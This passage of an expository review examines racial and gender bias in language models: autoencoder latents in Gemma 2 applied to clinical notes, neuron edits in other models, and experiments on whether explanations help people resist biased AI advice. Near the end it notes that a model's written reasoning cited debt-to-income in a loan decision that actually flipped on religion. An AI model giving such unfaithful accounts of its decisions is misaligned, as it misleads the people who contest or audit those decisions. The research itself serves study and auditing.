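The formula doesn't guarantee that. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that one concept can be split across several latents, and that a specialised latent can take over part of a broader concept. An inactive latent therefore doesn't prove that the information is absent.

### A latent that predicts race

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, used two chat models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with two and nine billion parameters. For each, they used an existing autoencoder with about 16,000 latents, which other researchers had trained on activations from the model's middle layer.

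They ran the models on discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, using one summary for each adult patient who had reported being Black or white. They recorded each latent's highest activation in each summary. They then trained a linear classifier to predict the patient's race from these values, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero.

In both models, the most predictive latent responds to the term "African-American". It alone separated Black from white patients with an AUROC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one. Ahsan and Wallace point out that only 4.3% of the summaries mention race, so the task is harder than searching for the word.

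That figure doesn't show how much the latent infers, because the mentions may be concentrated in Black patients' summaries. As an extreme case, suppose one patient in ten is Black and every mention of race occurs in a Black patient's summary. Then 43% of Black patients' summaries would state the patient's race. A detector that responded only to these mentions would rank those patients correctly and guess the rest, for an AUROC of 0.43 + 0.57 / 2 ≈ 0.72. Testing the latent only on summaries that never mention race would show how much it infers.

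The passages that activated the latent most strongly are better evidence that it responds to more than the word. Some described conditions that are more common in Black patients, such as preterm labour and high blood pressure in pregnancy. Others mentioned cocaine use, gunshot wounds, incarceration or an altercation with the police. Ahsan and Wallace found a similar latent in gpt-oss-20b, a larger open model from OpenAI. That latent responded, for example, to a note about a woman whose son was in prison.

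Here, inspecting the model's internals suggested what to test, which swaps can't do. Ahsan and Wallace chose the conditions for their later experiments because the latent activated on them. A tester might well have thought of cocaine anyway, but the passages that activate a latent most can also contain associations that nobody would have guessed.

### Labels made for cars and roads

To recognise such a latent, a researcher needs to know what each of the 16,000 latents responds to. The website Neuronpedia publishes a short description of each one, based on general text. Many of these descriptions did not fit hospital notes:

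| Original description | Description based on hospital notes |
|---|---|
| Vehicle maintenance and repairs | Medical procedures and replacements, often of valves or other devices |
| Highway development and improvements | Access to blood vessels, dialysis or blood flow |
| Items and services that require stock management | Scheduling, communication and discharge of patients |

The first latent had responded to mentions of replacing car parts, and in hospital notes it responded to heart valve replacement. The second probably got its label from words such as "bypass". A search of the original labels for medical concepts would have missed both latents.

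Ahsan and Wallace therefore had Llama 3.1 70B write new descriptions. For each latent, they gave the model the ten passages from hospital notes that activated the latent most and ten that did not activate it. They scored each description by whether it could be used to identify which other passages activated the latent.

Even a better label only summarises examples. The new description of the key latent in the smaller model is the term "African-American" ethnicity, with no mention of cocaine or prison. The researchers found those associations by reading the passages themselves.

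### Strengthening the latent

A latent that responds to both cocaine and Black patients shows that the model associates the two, which may or may not affect its decisions. To test for an effect, Ahsan and Wallace strengthened the latent while the models read descriptions of 500 hospital stays. They asked the models to state the patient's race, say whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent, and explain the answer. *Hurtful Words* had earlier found that SciBERT's output about a belligerent patient varied with the patient's race.

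The edit adds a multiple of the strongest activation in the list, $z_{\max}$, to the chosen latent $r$:

$$z'_r = z_r + \alpha\, z_{\max}$$

The decoder then turns the edited list back into an activation, and the model continues from there. The table shows the change in the share of patients judged to be at risk and how often the model stated the intended race.

| Model | Black latent: change in "yes" answers | Stated race as Black | White latent: change in "yes" answers | Stated race as white |
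|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.51 | 100% | −0.01 | 80% |
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.80 | 78% | +0.09 | 100% |

None of the explanations gave the patient's race as a reason. In one example, the smaller model first answered that the note did not mention race and that the patient was not at risk. After the edit, it described the patient as African American and at risk, citing stress, anxiety and medication for a mental health condition. This is another unverbalized bias, although the explanations were checked only by searching for words such as "African" and "racial".

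The effect is large, but three features of the experiment make it hard to say how much race affects the models in ordinary use. First, the researchers chose the strength $\alpha$ on 100 other cases by dividing the share of "yes" answers by a measure of how unnatural the text had become. This favours strengths that produce many "yes" answers, so 0.51 and 0.80 don't estimate the effect of an ordinary mention of race.

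The latent also responds to gunshot wounds and altercations with the police. Strengthening it may therefore signal violence as well as race to the model, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Ahsan and Wallace describe the edit as making the patient "more Black", which assumes that race is what changed the answer.

The comparison with white patients is also imperfect. In the middle layers, every latent for "white" also responded to phrases such as "white blood cell", so the researchers used latents from later layers. They could have measured the effect of race more directly by writing "Black" or "white" into the same 500 descriptions and comparing the answers, but they did not report such a test for belligerence.

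### Deleting the latent from invented patients

Ahsan and Wallace then tried the opposite edit, setting the latent to zero while the models wrote 500 stories about patients with a given condition. As an alternative, they added a sentence to the prompt telling the models to avoid demographics that only reflect stereotypes. The table shows the share of stories about Black patients.

| Condition and model | Original | With latent deleted | With instruction |
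|---|---|---|---|
| Uterine fibroids (9B) | 99% | 73% | 84% |
| History of cocaine abuse (2B) | 88% | 46% | 64% |
| Gestational hypertension (2B) | 85% | 52% | 71% |

The instruction lowered the share by 18 percentage points on average, and deleting the latent lowered it by 34. Instructions can have the opposite effect in other models. When Zack and colleagues told GPT-4 to avoid bias, it overrepresented women and Black patients for every disease.

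The table treats a lower share as better, which isn't always right. Fibroids are more common in Black women, so the share should exceed their share of the population. Ahsan and Wallace don't compare the results with real patients. They also chose conditions to which the latent responded strongly, so deleting it should work best on these.

Part of the drop could also come from the autoencoder itself. Its reconstruction is never perfect, so replacing an activation with an edited reconstruction changes more than the edited latent. Lamsiyah and colleagues give a formula that avoids this by adding only the intended change to the original activation:

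$$h' = h + D(z' - z)$$

Ahsan and Wallace rebuilt the activations from the edited latents instead, and they don't report how an unedited reconstruction would have changed the stories.

### Deleting the latents from clinical decisions

The harder tests were about specific patients. In three tasks, a model read a description of a real hospital stay and judged whether the patient was at risk of one of the same three conditions. The researchers left out notes that already discussed the condition. The other two tasks used Q-Pain, a set of invented cases in which every patient should receive pain medication. Each case had two versions, one with a Black patient and one with a white patient.

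To detect small effects, they compared logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. The gap is

$$\Delta = (\text{logit}_{\text{yes}} - \text{logit}_{\text{no}})_{\text{Black}} - (\text{logit}_{\text{yes}} - \text{logit}_{\text{no}})_{\text{white}}$$

If a model gives a 50% probability of "yes" for a white patient, a gap of 0.51 raises it to 62% for the same patient described as Black, and a gap of 0.15 raises it to 54%. If the probability is already near 0% or 100%, neither gap is likely to change the answer. Ahsan and Wallace don't report how many answers changed.

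They expanded the edit to every latent whose new description concerned race or ethnicity, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger. The last column shows how much deleting these latents reduced the difference between the "yes" and "no" logits.

| Task | Model | Gap before the repair | Effect of deletion on the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 0.15 | 0.8% |
| Gestational hypertension | 2B | 0.18 | 1.1% |
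| Pain medication | 2B | 0.17 | 0.01% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 0.51 | 2.9% |
| Pain medication | 9B | −0.20 | 0.3% |

All five gaps were statistically significant. On pain medication, the smaller model favoured Black patients and the larger one favoured white patients.

Deleting the latents barely changed the outputs. The racial gap shrank by 0.05 for fibroids and 0.03 for gestational hypertension, and stayed the same in the other three tasks. Deleting them in five layers instead of one did not help. A sentence telling the model not to make assumptions based on race worked better. It significantly reduced the gap in four of the five tasks but overcorrected in the fifth, cocaine abuse, where the model leaned towards "yes" for white patients.

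Comparing the outputs for the two versions had already revealed all five gaps. The latents did little to explain them, since no race latent changed the logits by more than about 0.07.

Some of the gaps may also be justified. Ahsan and Wallace don't want to make positive rates equal across groups, for the same reason as Zhang and colleagues. They argue that race should not matter in these tasks because the question concerns evidence in one patient's notes. But the question in the prompt is whether the patient is "at risk", and a doctor might reasonably consider how common fibroids are among similar patients. Gaps in the pain cases are harder to justify, because every patient needed the medication.

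### Why the repair stopped working

Ahsan and Wallace suggest that the model stores race in a few places during simple tasks, but spreads it out and mixes it with clinical concepts when reading a long note. If the latents for cocaine or hypertension also carry racial associations, deleting only the latents labelled as race would leave those associations in place. Deleting the clinical latents as well would remove evidence that the model needs. A user would again have to decide whether each medical concept was standing in for race, which is the problem the method was meant to solve.

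This explanation fits the results, but the researchers did not test it. The notes stated the patient's race explicitly, and earlier layers may have copied its effects to other tokens before the edit at the middle layer. The autoencoder may also have missed some of the racial information, in which case deleting latents could not remove that part.

Karvonen and Marks' success with affine concept editing, which edits a single direction for race at every layer, suggests that the method matters as well as the task. Lamsiyah and colleagues compared methods on a different problem, controlling which language a model answers in. A direction computed directly from the activations scored 84.5, while one that used autoencoder latents scored 42.3, although the two also used different layers. They recommend trying a plain direction first when the concept is known, and consider autoencoders more useful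 for discovering concepts. Ahsan and Wallace did not try a plain direction on the clinical tasks, so it isn't known whether one would have closed the gaps.

Adding a fixed direction to a model's activations may also fail to correct its behavior. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports that failures of medical language models could be read from their activations, but that this kind of steering did not correct the failures. The study did not concern race or gender.

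### Race cues in three other models

Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, looked for race and ethnicity in single neurons of Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. An MLP's output is a sum over its neurons,

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_j a_j(x)\, v_j$$

where $a_j(x)$ is how active neuron $j$ is and $v_j$ is a fixed vector that the neuron adds to the activation. Hu and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise racial groups from the final layer's activations. They then searched the last four layers for neurons whose vectors pointed in the same direction as the classifier's weights. To interpret a neuron, they checked which words its vector makes more likely.

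Part of the text came from MIMIC-III. Some sentences named the patient's race, and others only hinted at it through a language or country of origin. The two kinds of sentence led to partly different neurons. Neurons found from explicit labels promoted words such as "Asian" or "African", while those found from hints promoted words such as "Moscow" or "Caribbean". The hints for white patients pointed to Russia because Russian was the language mentioned most often for them. One neuron in Qwen2.5-7B, found from explicit mentions of Black patients, promoted "racism", "Harlem" and "segregation".

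The researchers then asked the models to guess patients' race from sentences that contained only hints. Llama classified 395 of 537 white patients as Asian and rarely made other errors. Classifying white patients as Asian was also Qwen's most common error. Mistral's most common error was to classify white patients as Black.

Hu and colleagues tested whether the neurons caused these errors by reversing each neuron's effect, so that one that had promoted "Asian" now suppressed it. Editing the neurons found from explicit labels corrected all of Qwen's most common errors, about 80% of Llama's and 75% of Mistral's. Editing those found from hints worked less well. Stronger edits made the models unstable, and at the highest setting Qwen gave no usable answer 63% of the time.

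These corrections are less impressive than they look. The models had to choose among white, Black and Asian, and the reported results cover sentences about white patients that a model had misclassified. An edit that stops the model from answering "Asian" will automatically correct many of those errors, but it might also produce wrong answers for Asian patients.

Hu and colleagues found, as both earlier studies did, that race is spread across many parts of a model. Like Ahsan and Wallace, they also found that racial terms sit close to stereotypes and that editing a few units leaves some of the effect. The neurons differed between models, so a developer would have to find them again for each one. The study did not test whether the edits would change a diagnosis or a treatment.

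### Small models and one hospital

Ahsan and Wallace tested the effects of their latents only in the two Gemma 2 models, which date from 2024. In gpt-oss-20b, they found a similar latent but did not strengthen or delete it. All their real notes came from the same Boston hospital, and they compared only Black and white patients.

Newer models may behave differently from older ones on pain treatment. Q-Pain found significant differences between groups in GPT-2 and GPT-3. Young and Matthews used 50 of its cases in their audit of 17 newer models and found no racial or sex difference that remained significant after correction. In 237 of 238 comparisons on these cases, they ruled out a difference of more than a quarter of a point on a ten-point pain scale.

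Both results can be right, because a shift in the logits can be too small to change an answer. The audit's opioid results were also too imprecise to rule out small differences. Measuring logits requires access to a model's output probabilities, but not an explanation of how the model computed them.

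## Whether people make fairer decisions when shown explanations

In many hospitals and companies, AI only gives advice and a person makes the final decision, so an explanation can prevent harm only if that person notices the problem and responds correctly. People often follow biased advice. Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe an experiment by Wilson and colleagues (2025) in which 528 people screened résumés with simulated language models that preferred candidates of certain races. The participants followed the models' advice up to 90% of the time. *BiasLab* (2026) reports that, in the same experiment, people without AI advice selected candidates from each group at equal rates.

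### Biased advice about patients

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians resist bad advice. The randomised trial included 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including test results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a likely cause.

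Two cases came without AI advice. Six others included estimates from an AI model, which was a standard model in three cases and a deliberately biased one in the other three. About half of the clinicians also saw explanations, which were heatmaps showing the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the model.

One model with a planted bias predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Another always predicted heart failure for patients with a body mass index of at least 30, according to a copy of the trial's registration on Syfrah. None of the planted biases concerned gender or ethnicity.

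Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. Standard AI advice raised it by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 with them. Biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 with them. Explanations therefore reduced the loss by about 2.3 points, a difference that was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the trial doesn't rule out a moderate benefit but gives no reason to expect a full recovery.

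Accuracy on the diagnosis affected by the bias probably fell by more than the overall 11.3 points. Each model was biased about only one of the three diagnoses and gave standard predictions for the other two. If accuracy on those two stayed the same, accuracy on the third fell by about 34 points.

According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heatmaps for the age-biased model highlighted signs of age such as low bone density. To benefit from a heatmap, a clinician had to notice that the model was relying on bones instead of lungs, ignore its prediction, and work out the right diagnosis. Comparing the model's errors for patients over and under 80 would have exposed the bias without a heatmap.

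Heatmaps may add little even when the AI's advice is sound. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with AI advice, and 88.5% with advice and heatmaps. The increase from adding heatmaps was not significant.

### Highlighted words and stereotyped occupations

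Explanations of text should be easier to read, because a highlighted "she" points directly to gender. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested such highlights with 600 people recruited online. The participants read 14 short biographies and decided whether each one described a professor or a teacher, earning a small bonus for every correct answer.

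The researchers trained two simple models for this task. One could use only job-related words such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and the other only words that predict gender, such as pronouns, "husband" and "wife". They chose biographies on which the two models agreed, so every participant received the same 14 recommendations. One group saw no explanation, and each of the other two saw LIME highlights from a different model.

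The AI classified eight people correctly. It mistook three female professors for teachers and three male teachers for professors, so all six mistakes followed gender stereotypes.

| | No explanation | Job-related words | Gendered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' accuracy | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
| Perceived fairness of the AI (1 to 5) | not asked | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Gender gap in professors mistaken for teachers | 19.3 points | larger | 9.7 points |

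Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But people considered the AI much less fair when they saw gendered words highlighted, although its recommendations were the same. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a University of Texas summary by Gallaga, reports that these people were also 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI than people who saw job-related words. Participants who considered the AI least fair overrode 52% of its recommendations, compared with 31% for those who considered it most fair.

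The overrides changed how fair the final decisions were. Gendered highlights halved the gap in professors mistaken for teachers and reduced the gap in teachers mistaken for professors. Job-related highlights widened both gaps because they made the recommendations look reasonable, which led people to accept more of the stereotyped ones.

### Why a highlighted word doesn't show that a decision is wrong

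The gendered highlights reduced the gaps without helping people recognise mistakes. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that participants became more likely to override the AI when it classified a woman as a teacher, whether or not she was one. A highlighted "she" shows that the model used gender, but it gives no evidence about whether the woman is a professor.

Given the mix of biographies in the experiment, the gender gap can shrink without any gain in accuracy. The AI classified six women as teachers and was right about three of them. Suppose a participant distrusts these recommendations and overrides two, one wrong and one right. The number of correct answers stays the same, because one woman professor is now classified correctly and one woman teacher is now mistaken for a professor. But the share of women professors mistaken for teachers falls from three in four to two in four. Since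 the AI made no such mistake about men, the gender gap in this error falls from 75 to 50 points.

A more faithful explanation would not have solved this problem. The researchers used logistic regression, a simple model with a fixed weight for each word, so that the highlights would reflect what the models did.

The size of the improvement also depends on the study's design. The researchers included only errors that followed stereotypes, because these are the most common in practice, and left out biographies that were easy to classify. With a more accurate AI, the same distrust would lead people to override more correct recommendations.

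### Asking people to look for bias

Wang and colleagues gave people a more direct task in a small addition to their study of hate speech classifiers. Six annotators worked with 48 comments about race, half classified by BERT and half by Qwen3-4B. They first judged for themselves whether a comment was toxic. They then saw three explanations of the model's prediction and rated from 1 to 5 how much the prediction seemed to rely on racial bias or stereotypes. They also rated how easy each explanation was to interpret.

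The researchers compared the bias ratings with individual unfairness, which they had measured with counterfactual swaps.

| Explanation | Correlation of bias ratings with unfairness | Ease of interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, ignoring the sign | 0.43 | 2.9 |
| Attention | 0.40 | 2.3 |
| Occlusion, with the sign | 0.34 | 2.8 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Gradient times input (norm) | 0.12 | 3.2 |
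| Gradient times input (mean) | −0.08 | 2.4 |

Occlusion worked better when the display did not show whether a word pushed the prediction towards or away from "toxic". Four of the six annotators said displays without this information helped them more. The explanation the annotators found easiest to interpret was one of the least useful, although the same method had been among the best at automatically flagging Qwen3-4B's unfair predictions.

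These results are more encouraging than those of the other two experiments, but the task was easier. The annotators had to judge whether the model relied on race, which is close to what the highlights show, and they made no decision that could help or harm anyone. Schoeffer and colleagues' participants had to decide whether a recommendation was wrong, and the clinicians also had to find the right diagnosis.

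The study also had no group that rated bias without seeing an explanation, so some of the correlation may come from the comments themselves. Even the best method accounts for only about 19% of the variation in unfairness. If each comment counts once, a correlation of 0.43 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.6.

### When the explanation shows a proxy

A highlighted pronoun makes people think of gender, but a highlighted proxy, such as a women's college, may not. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) tested this difference in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*. They added a gender and a university to real loan applications from a lending website, and trained models that were biased against women or against graduates of women's colleges.

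Participants saw ten applicants, five women and five men, and predicted whether each would repay on time. The AI predicted on-time repayment for two of the women and three of the men. Some participants also saw a chart of how much each feature had contributed to the AI's prediction. Each profile showed either the applicant's gender or their university, but not both. The researchers did not mention fairness until the participants had finished these ten cases.

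The charts helped people notice the bias when the model used gender directly, but not when it used the college. People who saw the charts agreed more with the biased predictions and made less fair decisions in both cases, even though the charts had helped them notice the bias in the first.

This seems to conflict with Schoeffer and colleagues' finding that gendered highlights led to more overrides. The two studies used different tasks and displays, and neither shows which difference matters. Goyal and colleagues cite another experiment in which explanations made people's decisions less fair even after the AI's advice was no longer available.

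Telling participants about the bias directly worked better. Before a second set of ten applicants, the researchers told them that the model's positive predictions were unevenly distributed between men and women. Some also learned which universities were strongly associated with women. When the bias operated through the applicant's university, participants needed both facts, or one of them together with the charts, to recognise the unfairness. They then predicted on-time repayment for more of the disadvantaged applicants, which made the decisions fairer.

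The useful information here came from comparing the model's outputs for men and women and from knowing who attends which college, neither of which the feature chart could show. Goyal and colleagues also cite work by Dodge and colleagues in which people noticed unfair differences more easily when an explanation showed the outcomes of similar cases. Such an explanation resembles a counterfactual swap because it lets people compare how the AI treats two applicants.

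### Showing people how biased the AI is

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, designed a chart that shows the size and direction of an AI's ethnic bias and how much each feature contributes to it. In their experiment, 48 people without legal training decided whether to grant parole to candidates modelled on real US criminal records. The researchers gave the same criminal histories to men and women and to Black and white candidates, so a difference in treatment could not reflect a difference in records.

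Every participant decided 8 cases alone, 16 with AI advice, and 32 with advice and the chart. The researchers simulated both the advice and the charts. For each participant, they calculated the gap in accuracy between groups of candidates, regardless of which group the participant judged more accurately. The table shows the average gaps in percentage points. The last row is the calculated gap that chance alone would produce for someone who is right 60% of the time about every group, which was roughly the participants' accuracy.

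| Gap in accuracy | Alone (8 cases) | AI advice (16 cases) | Advice and chart (32 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male and female candidates | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Black and white candidates | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Expected without any bias | 27 | 19 | 14 |

Daish and colleagues conclude that the explanations reduced bias, and most of the reductions they report are statistically significant. But the gaps are no larger than chance would produce, and they shrink as the number of cases grows, as chance gaps do. With four men and four women, someone who judges three of the men and two of the women correctly has a gap of 25 points. The researchers ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the different numbers of cases would not distort the results, but the pattern in the table suggests that they did. An experiment with equal numbers of cases in each condition could settle whether the chart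 helps.

None of these experiments showed people a language model's written reasoning, the explanation they are now most likely to see. That reasoning often cites qualifications or finances and leaves out the social factor that changed the decision. It may therefore make people accept more stereotyped recommendations, as Schoeffer and colleagues' job-related highlights did, but this needs a direct test.

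### Contesting a decision and choosing what to check

The case for explanations is stronger when the person using them can't test the model. A rejected loan applicant usually sees one decision and can't swap details in the application to see whether the result changes, or compare error rates across groups. A stated reason gives the applicant something to challenge, such as an income that the bank recorded incorrectly.

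The reason given for a decision can also reveal a proxy for a protected attribute. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) defines a form of proxy discrimination in which the explanation never mentions the protected attribute, but everyone it applies to has the same value of that attribute. An example would be refusing an applicant because she attended a women's college. People need background knowledge about the college to recognise this, and Goyal and colleagues' participants often had to be given it. The definition is also too strict to cover a refusal based on attending a college where 90% of the students are women.

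Challenging a decision's stated reason can succeed only if that reason is the real one. Claude Sonnet 4 cited the debt-to-income ratio in the loan decision that it reversed when the applicant's religion changed, so disputing that ratio would have missed the problem.

Auditors can also use explanations to decide which cases to check first. In Wang and colleagues' automated tests, the half of Qwen3-4B's predictions with the highest gradient scores contained nearly all the individual unfairness. An auditor can start with those and swap the group word to confirm the bias, or examine the case by hand if the word has no sensible substitute. Errors in the explanations may then waste some of the auditor's time, but they don't decide anyone's outcome.

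People can also use differences in outcomes to set priorities. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), 500 people compared pairs of simulated cases in which an AI agent had treated social groups differently, and chose which one should be reviewed first. They saw a description of the largest difference between groups instead of an explanation of the model.

An auditor who uses explanations to choose cases should also check a random sample of the rest. Explanation quality can differ between texts about men and women, so choosing only high-scoring cases may miss more of the biased decisions about one gender.
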